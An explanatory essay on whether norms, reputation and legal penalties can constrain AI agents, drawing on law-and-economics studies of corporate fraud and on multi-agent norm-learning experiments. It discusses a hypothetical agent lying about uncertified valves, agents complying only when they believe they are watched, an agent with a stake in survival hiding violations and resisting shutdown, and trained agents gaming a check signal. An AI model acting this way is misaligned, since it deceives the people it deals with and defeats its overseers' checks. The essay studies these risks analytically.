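# Learning norms from social feedback: can reputation and law constrain AI agents as they constrain corporations?

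## What norms, reputation and law do to a self-interested agent

Societies constrain people and companies largely by attaching consequences to what they do. Colleagues disapprove, customers leave, and courts award damages. Companies now give AI systems work such as buying, selling and negotiating, and researchers in law, economics and computer science are asking whether these systems could learn a community's norms from how it reacts to them, and whether a bad reputation or a fine could give them the incentives that a corporation has.

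Suppose a wholesaler of industrial valves uses a *language model agent* for purchasing. Such an agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, in this case by searching catalogues, writing emails and placing orders. The wholesaler is its *principal*, the company on whose behalf it acts. A factory wants valves certified to a certain pressure, and the agent has found a much cheaper batch with no certificate. The agent will win the contract if it describes the batch as certified, but lose it to a rival if it describes the batch accurately. Suppose also that the agent is self-interested in a thin sense, meaning that it picks whatever serves its objective (here, the wholesaler's profit) and gives honesty no weight of its own.

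Suppose the valve agent lies and the factory's engineer finds out. She can write back that this is a disgraceful way to do business. Such a rebuke often works between people, partly because they feel anxious about violating what others expect even before they act. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes this anxiety as a learned "sense of should". The valve agent may not have it. The agent can learn from her message that this customer considers the description a violation, but the message doesn't make the agent worse off unless something else follows.

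The engineer can also warn other factories. An agent's *reputation* is what others believe about it from its past conduct, when they use that belief to decide how to treat it. The lie now makes the agent lose contracts, which it does pursue. But the agent gains from the lie today and loses the orders next quarter, so it will ignore the loss if its objective covers only the current deal.

The factory can also sue. A court can cancel the contract and award damages, and a regulator can add a fine. Together these deter lying if its expected cost exceeds its expected gain. But the wholesaler pays, and the agent has no money of its own for a court to take. The judgment changes the agent's conduct only through what the wholesaler or the agent's developer does next.

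The angry email, the lost orders and the fine are all *sanctions*, consequences that others impose on an agent for its conduct. Praise can count too. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024) defines a sanction as a positive, negative or neutral reaction of one agent to another. If the wholesaler's software blocks any offer without a valid certificate number, it prevents the false offer without sanctioning the agent. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) treats this as "regimented" enforcement and notes that it may limit the agent's autonomy.

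Wholesalers themselves have reason to want lying punished. In an example with two rivals, each earns 6 if both describe their goods honestly. If only one lies, the liar earns 8 and the honest one earns 1. If both lie, factories stop trusting descriptions, pay for their own tests and offer less, so each wholesaler earns 3. Each wholesaler earns 2 more by lying, whatever the other does, so both lie and earn 3 instead of 6. This is a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. A sanction that costs a liar more than 2 makes honesty the better choice for each wholesaler, so both earn 6.

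### A norm as a shared classification

Most accounts of law give the state the job of imposing that sanction. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast asked how far law can work without state enforcement. In *What is Law?* (2012), they built a model in which ordinary traders do all the punishing, and they restated it in plain words in a later review, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014).

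The model has one seller and two buyers, who trade repeatedly. In any period, the seller may get a chance to cut a corner at a buyer's expense. Each buyer has a view, hidden from the seller and the other buyer, of which shortcuts count as breach of contract. A wronged buyer can respond only by not buying for a period. By assumption, a boycott by one buyer is too weak to deter the seller, but a boycott by both is strong enough. For example, suppose that lying about uncertified valves saves the seller 15 and that each buyer brings in a profit of 10 per period. Ignoring the discount on later losses, a boycott by one buyer costs the seller 10, so the lie is still profitable, while a boycott by both costs 20 and makes the lie unprofitable.

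So the buyers need each other, and that gives them two problems.

One problem is coordination. Buyer B sees what the seller did to buyer A, but has to work out whether it counts as breach and whether A will reach the same answer and stay away too. If B boycotts alone, B loses a period's trade without deterring the seller. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is a *classification institution*, a person or body that labels conduct as breach or not breach. It has no enforcement power, but it works because every trader consults it and knows that the others do too.

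The other problem is why B would make a sacrifice to punish a wrong done to A, since the model assumes B doesn't care about A. B does it to protect itself in future. By joining the boycott, B shows everyone that it still finds the arrangement worth keeping up. If B sits out, the others infer that joint punishment has ended, and the seller is free to cheat B next. Joining is worth the sacrifice only if the public labels cover enough of what B privately regards as breach.

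An institution that ignores either buyer's complaints loses that buyer's participation, and without it deterrence fails. Buyers also have to predict how the institution will label new cases, so Hadfield and Weingast conclude that its rules must be public, clear, stable and general, and its reasoning impersonal and open to evidence. Legal philosophers had long listed such features as marks of the rule of law, and in this model they are conditions for getting self-interested people to punish. A footnote in the review adds that the rules have to protect only those whose participation the enforcement needs, so the model does not imply protection for a trader whose boycott would make no difference.

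On this account, a *norm* is a group's shared classification of conduct as acceptable or not, backed by its members' reactions to violations. It differs from a private opinion because any representative member of the group is expected to share it. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) defines an *institution* broadly, as any settled process that produces such classifications, including courts, legislatures and a conversation among co-workers about whether it was all right to leave the milk out. Hadfield and Weingast call an order *legal* when an identifiable body states the classifications. Official force may then strengthen the order, but they doubt that the rule of law could survive on force alone.

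The model is attractive for thinking about AI agents because it requires so little of the seller, who needs a stake in future trade and accurate beliefs about what the buyers will do, but no taste for fairness. However, it assumes that the buyers observe everything the seller does, whereas a factory that buys valves may not learn for years that they lacked a certificate. The proof shows that such an order can sustain itself once it exists, but doesn't explain how one starts.

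According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people follow a norm because they prefer to conform when they expect others to conform and believe others think they should. Such a norm can exist even where nobody can be seen obeying it. The encyclopedia's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share. They would have had no need to avoid others in this way if the norm of reciprocity had disappeared.

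This disagreement affects how to build an agent. Hadfield and Weingast's view implies that good predictions and a long enough horizon can be enough to make the valve agent honest. On Bicchieri's account of what motivates people, an agent with perfect knowledge of the group may still lack the preference that leads humans to follow norms, and someone will have to build it in.

Norms need not be good under either account. A price-fixing ring, for example, has norms and enforces them. Norms also can't be handed to the agent as a list. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) points out that even whether a driver broke a numerical speed limit can depend on visibility and whether children were nearby. The paper argues that the rule in force can drift from the announced rule because courts enforce rules imperfectly and bystanders enforce them informally.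 Agents will often have to learn the rule in force from what happens in practice.

A sanction may be hard to interpret. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) note in *Reading the Room* that people often sanction through silence, avoidance or exclusion, without saying which rule was broken. If the factory just stops answering, the agent has to work out whether the reason was the price, the delivery date or the lie. Doing this from interaction takes what the paper calls normative competence. It helps if the agent can see others being sanctioned. *A theory of appropriateness* conjectures that newcomers feel pressure to conform when they see sanctions aimed at other people, which is why it matters whether a sanction is *public*, meaning that every agent in the group can observe it and learn from it.

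### Three things that "internalise" can mean

If the agent now describes its valves correctly, whether it has internalised the norm depends on the definition, and the literature doesn't agree on one. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* uses "internalization" for the phase in which norms enter an agent's decision-making at all. *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* reserves the term for cases where following the norm has become an end in itself, rather than a way to avoid sanctions. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) defines it as a tendency to follow the majority even when this lowers one's own fitness, which would include following a dishonest majority.

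An agent can know a norm without complying with it, comply to avoid sanctions, or comply even when it expects no sanction. Only the last is *internalisation* in the strict sense.

A tester can check whether an agent knows a norm by giving it new cases and seeing whether it predicts how the factories will react, such as whether they will object if the certificate expired last month or the photograph shows a different batch. An agent that gets every answer right may still lie, since a good swindler also has to know what buyers count as honest dealing. Everyday conduct is weak evidence of whether an agent knows the norm, because an agent that doesn't know it will also look honest if it never has a reason to lie.

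**Complying because of sanctions.** The test for this is to vary the sanction and hold everything else constant. If lies become rarer when factories start inspecting deliveries, and return when the inspections stop, then the inspections were preventing them. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, compare this to drivers who brake for a speed camera and accelerate after it. Such an agent treats the norm as a *price*, which fails to deter it when nobody notices the violation, or when the gain is big enough to outweigh the sanction. One should therefore also test the agent with a contract worth ten times more. Compliance of this kind still has value, and societies largely accept it for speed limits.

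**Complying when no sanction is expected.** The agent knows the norm, stands to gain from lying, believes that nobody will ever find out, and still writes "uncertified". *How we learn social norms* gives a further sign, that the person follows the norm even when those around them don't. Only the agent's belief about being watched matters, so an experimenter may record everything as long as the agent doesn't suspect it.

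If the agent lies when it thinks it is unobserved, its compliance was conditional. If it tells the truth, then according to Baum and colleagues this counts in its favour only if it couldn't tell the test from a real situation, and no test can check that. Truthful answers are therefore weaker evidence than lies, and they get weaker as agents get better at recognising tests. Truthful answers across many differently disguised tests may still raise confidence in an agent that is poor at spotting them, but they fall short of proof.

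*The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* describes internalised norms as goals in themselves, or as part of a person's utility function, the ranking of outcomes that economists use to represent what someone wants. Under the second description, if lying lowers the valve agent's utility by 20, the agent will lie in secret for a gain of 50 but not for a gain of 15. Baum and colleagues have a stricter standard in mind for certain norms, under which the gain shouldn't count as a reason at all. In their example, an email agent must keep its principal's messages confidential while negotiating. Closing the deal is no reason to disclose a message, but a threat to somebody's safety might be, because that reason comes from another norm and not from the task. An agent that stays honest when unwatched has therefore shown, at most, that the loss of utility from lying exceeds the gain on offer.

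One might not want an agent to internalise every norm. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* notes that internalisation reduces flexibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to older theories of internalisation on the grounds that people pick up new norms quite easily when they change jobs or marry. An agent that trades in twenty markets should probably drop one market's invoicing customs when it trades in another, but it should stay honest about pressure ratings in all of them.

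### How a sanction gets back to the agent

A factory's complaint needs some way to influence the agent's next decision. A human salesman is influenced because he reads the complaint, remembers it and worries about his job. A complaint can influence an AI agent by three routes, which have quite different effects.

A developer can use the complaint in training by turning it into a low score and adjusting the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, so that similar lies become less likely. The change lasts and reaches every copy of the updated model. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, developers use rewards to train several agents at once, and each agent's results depend on what the others do. Buyers that boycott a seller then lower its reward directly, and training changes its parameters without anyone writing a rule about certificates. The scoring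 is the weak point because, as Baum and colleagues stress, training penalizes a violation only when the scoring registers it. If the scoring misses a lie that wins the contract, training rewards the lie.

Or the agent can read the complaint in its *context*, the text in front of the model while it works, such as an email, a customer rating, or its own notes from last week. This is fast because the model's parameters don't change, and it suits norms that belong to one group or change often, which Wynn and colleagues think pretraining can't keep up with. But the complaint may stop influencing the agent when it drops out of the context, and some agents write part of that context themselves, in summaries and notes. The agent's response to the complaint also depends on how its developer trained it, a point Baum and colleagues make about written rules. With different training, an agent that reads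 the engineer's email could correct its listings or stop selling to customers who inspect.

Finally, the feedback may reach only the developer. A lawsuit, a bad news story or a cancelled subscription can badly hurt the developer while the deployed agent gets no input from it and its parameters stay the same. The agent's behaviour changes only if the developer acts, for example by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or removing a tool. In the valve case the fine is one more step removed from the agent, because the wholesaler pays it, and the wholesaler may be just one of the developer's many customers.

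How feedback reaches the agent also affects how to interpret an improvement. If the agent becomes honest the day after the engineer's email arrives, it may have learned what factories object to, or it may be avoiding another complaint. In either case, the change could depend on the email still being in its context. A researcher could test this by deleting the email, offering the agent the uncertified batch again, and checking what it writes.

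## What keeps corporations in line and what an AI agent lacks

Suppose the valve wholesaler has no AI agent, and a human sales manager is deciding whether to call the uncertified batch certified. Economists' standard account of what could stop him comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from putting his time and money into something else. On this view, offenders may want the same things as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose.

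Becker wrote the offender's prospects as a formula. Y is the gain from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is utility, or how much the offender values a given sum:

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

An offender keeps the gain Y minus the punishment f with probability p, and otherwise keeps all of Y. For a company that cares only about its average profit, the offense is therefore worth Y − p × f. If the company would earn nothing by staying honest, deterrence requires p × f to be larger than Y, but a smaller penalty is enough if honesty would also earn something.

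For this company, a 20 percent chance of a 50 million fine deters as well as a 2 percent chance of a 500 million fine. But Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment. He added that none of the prominent theories explained why it would. In his own formula, likelihood matters more only for offenders who enjoy risk, because anyone who dislikes risk will fear the rare, enormous fine more.

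Inspectors and judges cost money, while raising the fine set by statute costs almost nothing, so a government that took the formula literally would inspect rarely and impose enormous fines. This approach works only as long as offenders can pay those fines.

Like Hadfield and Weingast's model, Becker's asks little of the offender, so it is tempting to apply it to software. (Whether a language model agent really does weigh costs in this way is an empirical matter, and the formula can't settle it.)

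### Future profit as a bond

Becker's f is a punishment that follows conviction. Customers can also punish a seller, without having to prove anything to a judge. Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that the threat of losing repeat business makes a seller keep its promises if the price is high enough. The price must exceed the seller's costs (leaving out those it could recover, for example by selling its equipment) by enough that the future profit it would lose by cheating is worth more than what it would gain.

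If the wholesaler earns 2 million a year above its costs from customers who trust it, that stream of profit is worth 20 million today at an interest rate of 10 percent. A lie that brings in 10 million but loses those customers is therefore a bad deal. The future profit works like a deposit that the wholesaler forfeits if it cheats, so one can call it a *reputational bond*.

Buyers pay for this bond through the higher price. If rivals push the price of valves down to cost, the wholesaler has no future profit to lose and its reputation no longer restrains it. The bond is also worth less to an impatient owner. An owner who badly needs cash and discounts the future at 25 percent a year values the same 2 million a year at only 8 million, so he takes the 10 million.

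This example combines the fine and the bond. A company would gain 10 million by selling falsely certified valves. Regulators catch such conduct with probability 0.2 and would then fine the company 30 million. Customers who heard about it would take away business worth 40 million. The figures below are in millions and assume that customers find out exactly when the regulators do.

| Case | Loss on detection | Expected loss (× 0.2) | Expected result of cheating |
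|---|---|---|---|
| Fine and lost business | 70 | 14 | −4 |
| Fine only | 30 | 6 | +4 |
| Fine only, company has assets of 5 | 5 | 1 | +9 |
| Agent that owns nothing and has no future business | 0 | 0 | +10 |

The company with assets of 5 million has already paid its gain out to its owners, so a court can't recover it from the company.

With the fine alone, regulators could restore deterrence by catching more than a third of violations or by raising the fine above 50 million. Neither would deter the company that has only 5 million, because even if regulators caught it every time, it would lose 5 million and gain 10. Adding the lost business back raises its expected loss to 9 million, almost all of it from lost business, which is nearly enough to deter it. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on how much business real companies lose when their misconduct becomes public.

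### What misconduct costs real companies

The best-known estimate concerns accounting fraud. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) collected all 585 actions for financial misreporting that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Justice began between 1978 and 2002. For each company, they identified the days when news of the case emerged, such as when the company admitted misreporting, an investigation was announced or charges were filed. They took the change in the company's share price on each of those days, subtracted the change in the overall stock market, and added up the differences.

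Shareholders lost an average of 25 percent on the first piece of bad news. Platinum Software's shares fell 64 percent when it announced that four top officers were leaving and that it would have to correct its published results. Over all the news days, the 384 companies with usable stock and accounting data lost an average of 38 percent of their market value, for a total of 152.5 billion dollars.

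Some of that fall only corrects an inflated price. Karpoff and his co-authors give the example of a company with assets of 100 that investors value at 150. Its managers overstate the assets by 10, and investors, applying the same multiple, now value it at 165. When the truth comes out, the value drops back to 150 even if nobody fines the company and every customer stays. They estimated that this correction accounted for 37.4 billion of the total, fines for 5.0 billion, and settlements of shareholder lawsuits for 8.6 billion. They attributed the remaining 101.5 billion, about 7.5 times the legal penalties, to lost reputation.

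Because the reputation figure is a remainder, it includes anything the study failed to measure, such as the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new accounting controls, which have little to do with what customers believe. It is also accurate only if investors, on average, correctly guessed the eventual fines and settlements. Other errors make the figure too small. About half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so some of their later losses are missing. The correction is probably too large, since it counts asset write-offs that had innocent causes. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but the errors would have to be huge for the legal penalties to exceed the reputational losses.

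The legal penalties were light. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies. Far more often, regulators or a court ordered a company to stop breaking the rules, which Karpoff and colleagues think costs a company very little. They also found that reputation losses were larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises that rest on trust because they aren't written in a form a court could enforce. We would expect this from Klein and Leffler's argument.

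*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) applied a similar method to companies that broke environmental law, with quite different results. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. It measured the fall in share prices over the two days around the first press report and compared it with the fines, which could be documented for 148 cases. The share-price losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so little or none of the loss can be attributed to reputation.

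The result has held up. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original period and confirmed it. They then ran it on more recent violations and found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no statistically significant reputational penalty on average. (One of the three worked on the original study too, so the replication is not fully independent.)

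### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Lying to investors ruins a company's reputation but poisoning a river doesn't, probably because people stop dealing with a company when they expect it to cheat *them*. An investor who learns that the accounts were false has good reason to doubt next year's accounts, and a lender has good reason to charge more interest. But a customer who learns that a paint manufacturer dumped solvents has learned nothing about the paint. The people downstream are angry, but they can't take their business away if they never bought the paint.

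Evidence on other kinds of misconduct mostly fits. When criminals steal customers' data from a company, the customers are among the victims. *Hacking Corporate Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024) found that after such breaches companies lose market value and brand value, and more of their customers leave. *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility* (Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, 2024) found that when companies tried to repair the damage after misconduct, share prices rose if the repair work was for shareholders or customers, but not if it was for other groups.

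Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation, though. Akey and his co-authors saw a similar loss of reputation after bad news about companies' social behaviour in general. Employees also seem to care about outsiders. Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* describes research that used LinkedIn profiles to track job changes at 735 large US companies between 2013 and 2020. More employees left after regulators penalised their company for harming people other than its shareholders. That category is broad, and some of those who left may have been victims themselves. Still, the finding suggests that a company can lose employees for harming strangers, and a two-day share price may not reflect that loss.

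The wholesaler's concern for its reputation therefore mainly protects the factory, which buys valves every quarter and can switch suppliers. If a valve bursts and gas drifts over the houses next door, the families there depend on the law, because they aren't customers and can't take their business elsewhere.

### When the law can't take enough

The law, too, is weaker against injurers who are *judgment-proof*, meaning that their assets are worth less than the harm they might cause (third row of the table above). *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that these injurers can lose no more than they own in court, so they ignore any harm beyond that amount. As a result, they take up dangerous activities too often and take too little care while doing them (Shavell, 2005).

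How poor an injurer can be before this happens depends on the legal rule. Suppose a valve importer's products have a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that costs other people 100 million. Testing every batch would cost 3 million and cut the chance to 5 percent. Testing is worthwhile for society because it prevents 5 million of expected harm.

Under *strict liability*, the importer pays for any accident, whether or not it tested. Testing lowers its chance of losing its assets by 5 percentage points, which justifies the 3 million cost only if it owns more than 60 million. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays for an accident only if it failed to test. Testing therefore removes the entire 10 percent risk of having to pay, which justifies the cost for any importer with more than 30 million. This is Shavell's reason for preferring negligence when injurers have limited assets. But the advantage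 shrinks as the injurer gets poorer, and an injurer with no assets has no reason to test under either rule.

Insurance may not fix this, because people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have a reason not to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm, so 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for harm he would never have had to pay for himself. If he does buy the policy, he may take even less care unless the insurer can monitor him.

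The same limit applies to rich companies when detection is unlikely. If regulators catch only 2 percent of violations worth 10 million each, the fine has to exceed 500 million to deter them, and few wholesalers have that much. Regulators can also end up reducing a very large fine. In 2003, they fined the telecoms company WorldCom, which was already bankrupt, 2.28 billion dollars for overstating its income, then cut the fine to 750 million. A company can also limit how much it can be made to pay by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary with hardly any assets.

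Penalties that companies can afford may not change what they do. A company that pays a fine and then offends again may have weighed the gain against the expected penalty, as in Becker's model, and found the offence still profitable. Repeat penalties are common enough to study. *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026), a news report on research at Cornell University, notes that employees leave faster when penalties come close together or involve new kinds of violation. A second penalty doesn't prove that the first failed to deter, because the company may have committed the later offence before regulators punished the earlier one.

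Companies can also try to change p and f. In the worked example, halving the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the expected loss from 14 million to 7 million, and cheating becomes profitable by 3 million. The company would therefore pay up to 3 million for weaker inspections. It is hard to establish whether companies do buy leniency. Akey and colleagues found that companies increase their political contributions after a data breach, but the companies might be seeking general goodwill. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, found no significant relation between legal penalties and company size, and so no sign that large companies were treated leniently. They could explain very little of why some violators paid more than others, which is a separate problem because a company can't accurately weigh a penalty it can't predict.

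### From the company to the agent

The accounting study contains a puzzle. Cheating cost shareholders far more than it gained them, and 585 companies were accused of it anyway.

The managers may have expected to get away with it, and that expectation may have been reasonable. Nobody knows how many companies falsify their accounts. Karpoff and his co-authors compared the number of companies that regulators acted against with the number that later corrected their accounts. The comparison suggests that regulators act in 40 percent of cases, or 80 percent if half of the corrections were innocent. The researchers warn that both figures are very rough. Neither figure includes companies that never corrected their accounts.

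The other answer is that shareholders bore most of the loss, while managers made the decision. Economists disagree about whether courts should punish companies at all for what their managers do. One argument for doing so is that shareholders can supervise managers more cheaply than the state can, and a fine gives them a reason to do it. The risk of personal loss also helps deter managers. The 585 cases named 2,381 individuals, 558 of whom faced criminal charges.

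Replacing the sales manager with an AI agent removes an employee who worries about his job and about prison. The wholesaler itself is as easy to deter as before. It still has assets and customers, and if it expects to lose money or customers over its agent's lies, it has a reason to choose an honest agent and check its work. But it now has to make the agent honest through instructions, training and supervision, and it may not know how.

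Noam Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual tools for controlling someone who acts on another's behalf, might all fail with AI agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which act at great speed and scale. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to turn 100,000 dollars into 1 million on a retail website within a few months. This agent would ignore a fine that arrives after its deadline, however large, just as a valve agent would if its objective covered only the current deal.

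The threat of being shut down or retrained can replace the threat of losing money only if an agent's objective gives some weight to staying in operation as it is. Giving an agent that objective is risky because it also gives the agent a reason to hide its violations and resist being switched off. Companies also hide violations to avoid punishment, but they need human employees to do it, and some of those employees disclose them.

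Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize legal economists for treating offenders who can't be found and offenders who can't pay as the same problem. A penalty can fail to reach an AI agent for either reason, or both. Registering an agent that trades anonymously would help a victim find somebody to sue, but the victim still couldn't collect from an agent that owns nothing.

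The table below lists what these pressures require and compares a solvent company with a typical AI agent in 2026. The right-hand column describes only the agent, since the company using it may well meet every condition.

| Condition | A solvent company | A present AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Something to lose | Yes. It has assets and future profits, and its managers have careers. | No. Its principal or developer bears the losses. Some legal scholars propose giving agents assets or legal standing. |
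| Lasting identity | Mostly. It has a registered name and a brand, though its owners can close it and start another. | Not by default. An operator can copy, rename or replace it, and a customer may not know which model it dealt with. |
| Likely detection | It varies. Auditors, regulators and employees find some violations, and nobody knows what share. | Partly. Software can record everything an agent does, but somebody has to read the records and understand them, and Kolt doubts that monitoring can keep up. |
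| Regard for the future | Usually. Its share price falls today if investors expect losses later. | Only if its objective extends beyond the current task. |
| Enforcers stronger than the offender | Usually. Courts can seize assets, but large companies can lobby and outspend regulators. | Mostly, while its operator controls the computers it runs on and is willing to stop it. No, if it gets out of that control. |

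## Training agents to learn norms from punishment

A deployed agent may lack most of what deters a company from misconduct, but researchers can supply all of it in a simulation. They can give each agent a score that punishment lowers, the same neural network from one episode to the next, an objective that extends beyond the next few moves, and neighbours who can see what it has been doing and punish it. The agent still has to learn, without being told, which conduct the group punishes. Most of the work on this problem predates today's language model agents. It uses small networks that start with random parameters and learn by trial and error, over many millions of steps, in environments resembling crude video games.

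The main example is the Classifier Norm Model from *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021). Its agents learn to predict whom the group will punish and then join in the punishing.

### A game in which everyone sees the sanctions

The setting is a *Markov game*. At each step, each player gets a partial view of the world's state and picks an action. The state and the actions together determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state.

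Vinitsky and colleagues add sanctions to this. Whenever agent i is in a position to punish agent j, there is a *sanctioning opportunity*. If i punishes j, the record shows z = 1, for disapproval. If i does nothing, it shows z = 0, for approval. (Counting silence as approval is convenient but crude, since a driver who doesn't honk at you may just be tired.)

In a *Markov game with public sanctions*, all players also receive the complete list of these opportunities after each step. Each entry has the form (i, j, c, z), where c is the context, or what agent i had observed when it decided. In principle c could be i's whole history, but in these experiments a single image is enough because agents change colour according to what they last did. The paper compares this to scolding a child who has chocolate all over its face without having seen it take the chocolate.

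Only the sanctions are public in this setting. Many earlier methods for getting selfish agents to cooperate required every agent to see the others' rewards, which would be awkward in commerce. The valve wholesaler won't publish its agent's objective, and the factory's engineer has no reward signal to publish, but both can post a complaint where others will read it. The setting also assumes that everybody knows which acts are sanctions, which would not hold if a factory punished someone by no longer answering emails.

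### A classifier and a reason to punish

Each agent has two networks. One is a *classifier*, which takes a context c and outputs Ψ(c), its estimate of the probability that the group would punish an agent that looks like this. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its *cross-entropy loss*, averaged over the M opportunities on the public list:

loss = (1/M) × sum of [ −z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

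Suppose the classifier outputs 0.9 for a grey agent. The loss on that entry is 0.11 if somebody then punishes the agent and 2.30 if nobody does. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses, and training pushes Ψ towards predicting whom the group punishes.

The other network is the *policy*, which chooses the agent's actions. It receives the classifier's yes-or-no prediction as an input, and training adjusts it to maximise the reward from the game plus an extra reward:

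- +α if the agent punishes and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5
- −β if the agent punishes and Ψ(c) is below 0.5
- 0 if the agent doesn't punish

An agent uses α and β to learn whom to punish, but it learns to comply only to avoid punishment, so it hasn't internalised the norm.

The willingness to punish, however, comes from the designers. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers punish to protect themselves, whereas these agents punish because the designers reward them for it. People may well learn this willingness too. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that informal rules about how to punish vary a lot between societies, which suggests that people can learn them from those around them.

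The way training weights punishments helps explain how a weak habit can grow into a norm. Punishments are rare, so each training batch contains 32 cases with punishment and 1,024 without, and the loss averages the two sets separately (the paper describes this in an appendix). Under this weighting, Ψ(c) ≥ 0.5 means that agents who look like c make up a larger share of the punished cases than of the unpunished ones, even if the group doesn't punish most of these agents.

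For example, suppose agents meet 100 grey agents and 100 red ones, and punish 10 of the grey agents and 2 of the red. Grey agents are then 83 percent of the punished cases and 48 percent of the unpunished ones, so a perfectly trained classifier would output 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.48), or about 0.64, for grey agents and about 0.24 for red ones. The group punished only one grey agent in ten, but now every agent earns α for punishing any grey agent it meets and loses β for punishing a red one.

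### Berries, apples and who gets zapped

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, sixteen agents eat red, green and blue berries, and can replant a berry patch in another colour. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so everyone gains if the agents agree on one. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry, the other half get 2 for a green one, and all get 1 for any other colour. They therefore disagree about which colour to plant, and each would rather eat than plant.

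In *Clean Up with Startup Problem*, agents eat apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow well only if the agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution and leave the other. If they clean both equally, apples grow no better than if they had cleaned neither.

Agents in both games punish with a short-range beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes the target from the game for another 25 steps. An agent takes on the colour of its latest planting or cleaning, and tends to turn grey when it only eats. The agents also zap each other for selfish reasons, such as getting to a berry first, so the public list mixes these hits with real disapproval.

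The team ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and Clean Up 10 times from different random starts. They set α to 0.2 and β to 0.4 in the first game, and to 1 and 2 in the second. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour came to fill more than half the field on average, and the agents got more total reward than ordinary learners with no such classifier or extra reward. In Clean Up, the agents concentrated on one kind of pollution and again got more total reward. These totals include the losses from being zapped but leave out α and β, so the designers' extra rewards didn't inflate them.

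Agents that deviated from the group's choice became more likely to be zapped, which made free riding less rewarding. The agents' improvement didn't come from fighting less, since the number of zaps stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and went up in Clean Up.

The agents also exploited the colour signal. Once a field is nearly all red, there is little left to plant, so a hard-working planter who stops to eat would turn grey and look like a free rider. In an early version of the game, agents rapidly recoloured berries just to keep their own colour. The team removed this behaviour by making agents less likely to turn grey as the field became more uniform. The agents had learned to avoid looking grey, whether or not their planting was useful. A valve agent could similarly learn to pass whatever checks its customers make without doing useful work.

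### Blue fields and forgotten violations

Some groups in Allelopathic Harvest settled on blue, although no agent prefers blue. If agents happen to plant blue early and zap those who don't, each classifier learns that planting blue is approved conduct, and α and β then reward everyone for enforcing it. Agents average 1 point per berry from a blue field and 1.5 from a red or green one. But an agent that starts planting red on its own gets zapped, and any red it manages to plant slows the growth of the berries everyone is eating.

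The norm is arbitrary because the classifier learns only from what the group punishes, not from what its members want. This is realistic, and Vinitsky and colleagues call it a feature for social science, but they also warn that in some games the method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms. The arbitrariness is a serious weakness in a commercial agent, because an agent that learned perfectly from public sanctions among price-fixers would help punish a seller who offered a discount.

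The second failure results from the method's early success. In the main experiments, the team stopped training the classifier after a fixed number of steps. When they let it keep learning in Clean Up, total reward rose sharply early on and then fell quickly.

They couldn't establish why, but suggest two explanations. One is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an old skill while training on new data. Once agents stop free riding, the public list no longer contains free riders, so the classifier gets no new examples of how the group treats them. Its prediction for them drifts, agents stop earning α for punishing them, and free riding returns. The other explanation is that agents keep firing some random shots after most free riders have stopped free riding. Those shots now hit mostly cooperators, and the classifier learns that the group punishes cooperation.

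Freezing the classifier avoids the collapse, but a frozen classifier can't follow a norm that changes. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines slow to discard outdated norms may help those norms persist. A developer could instead mix old examples into the training data, but these also go out of date.

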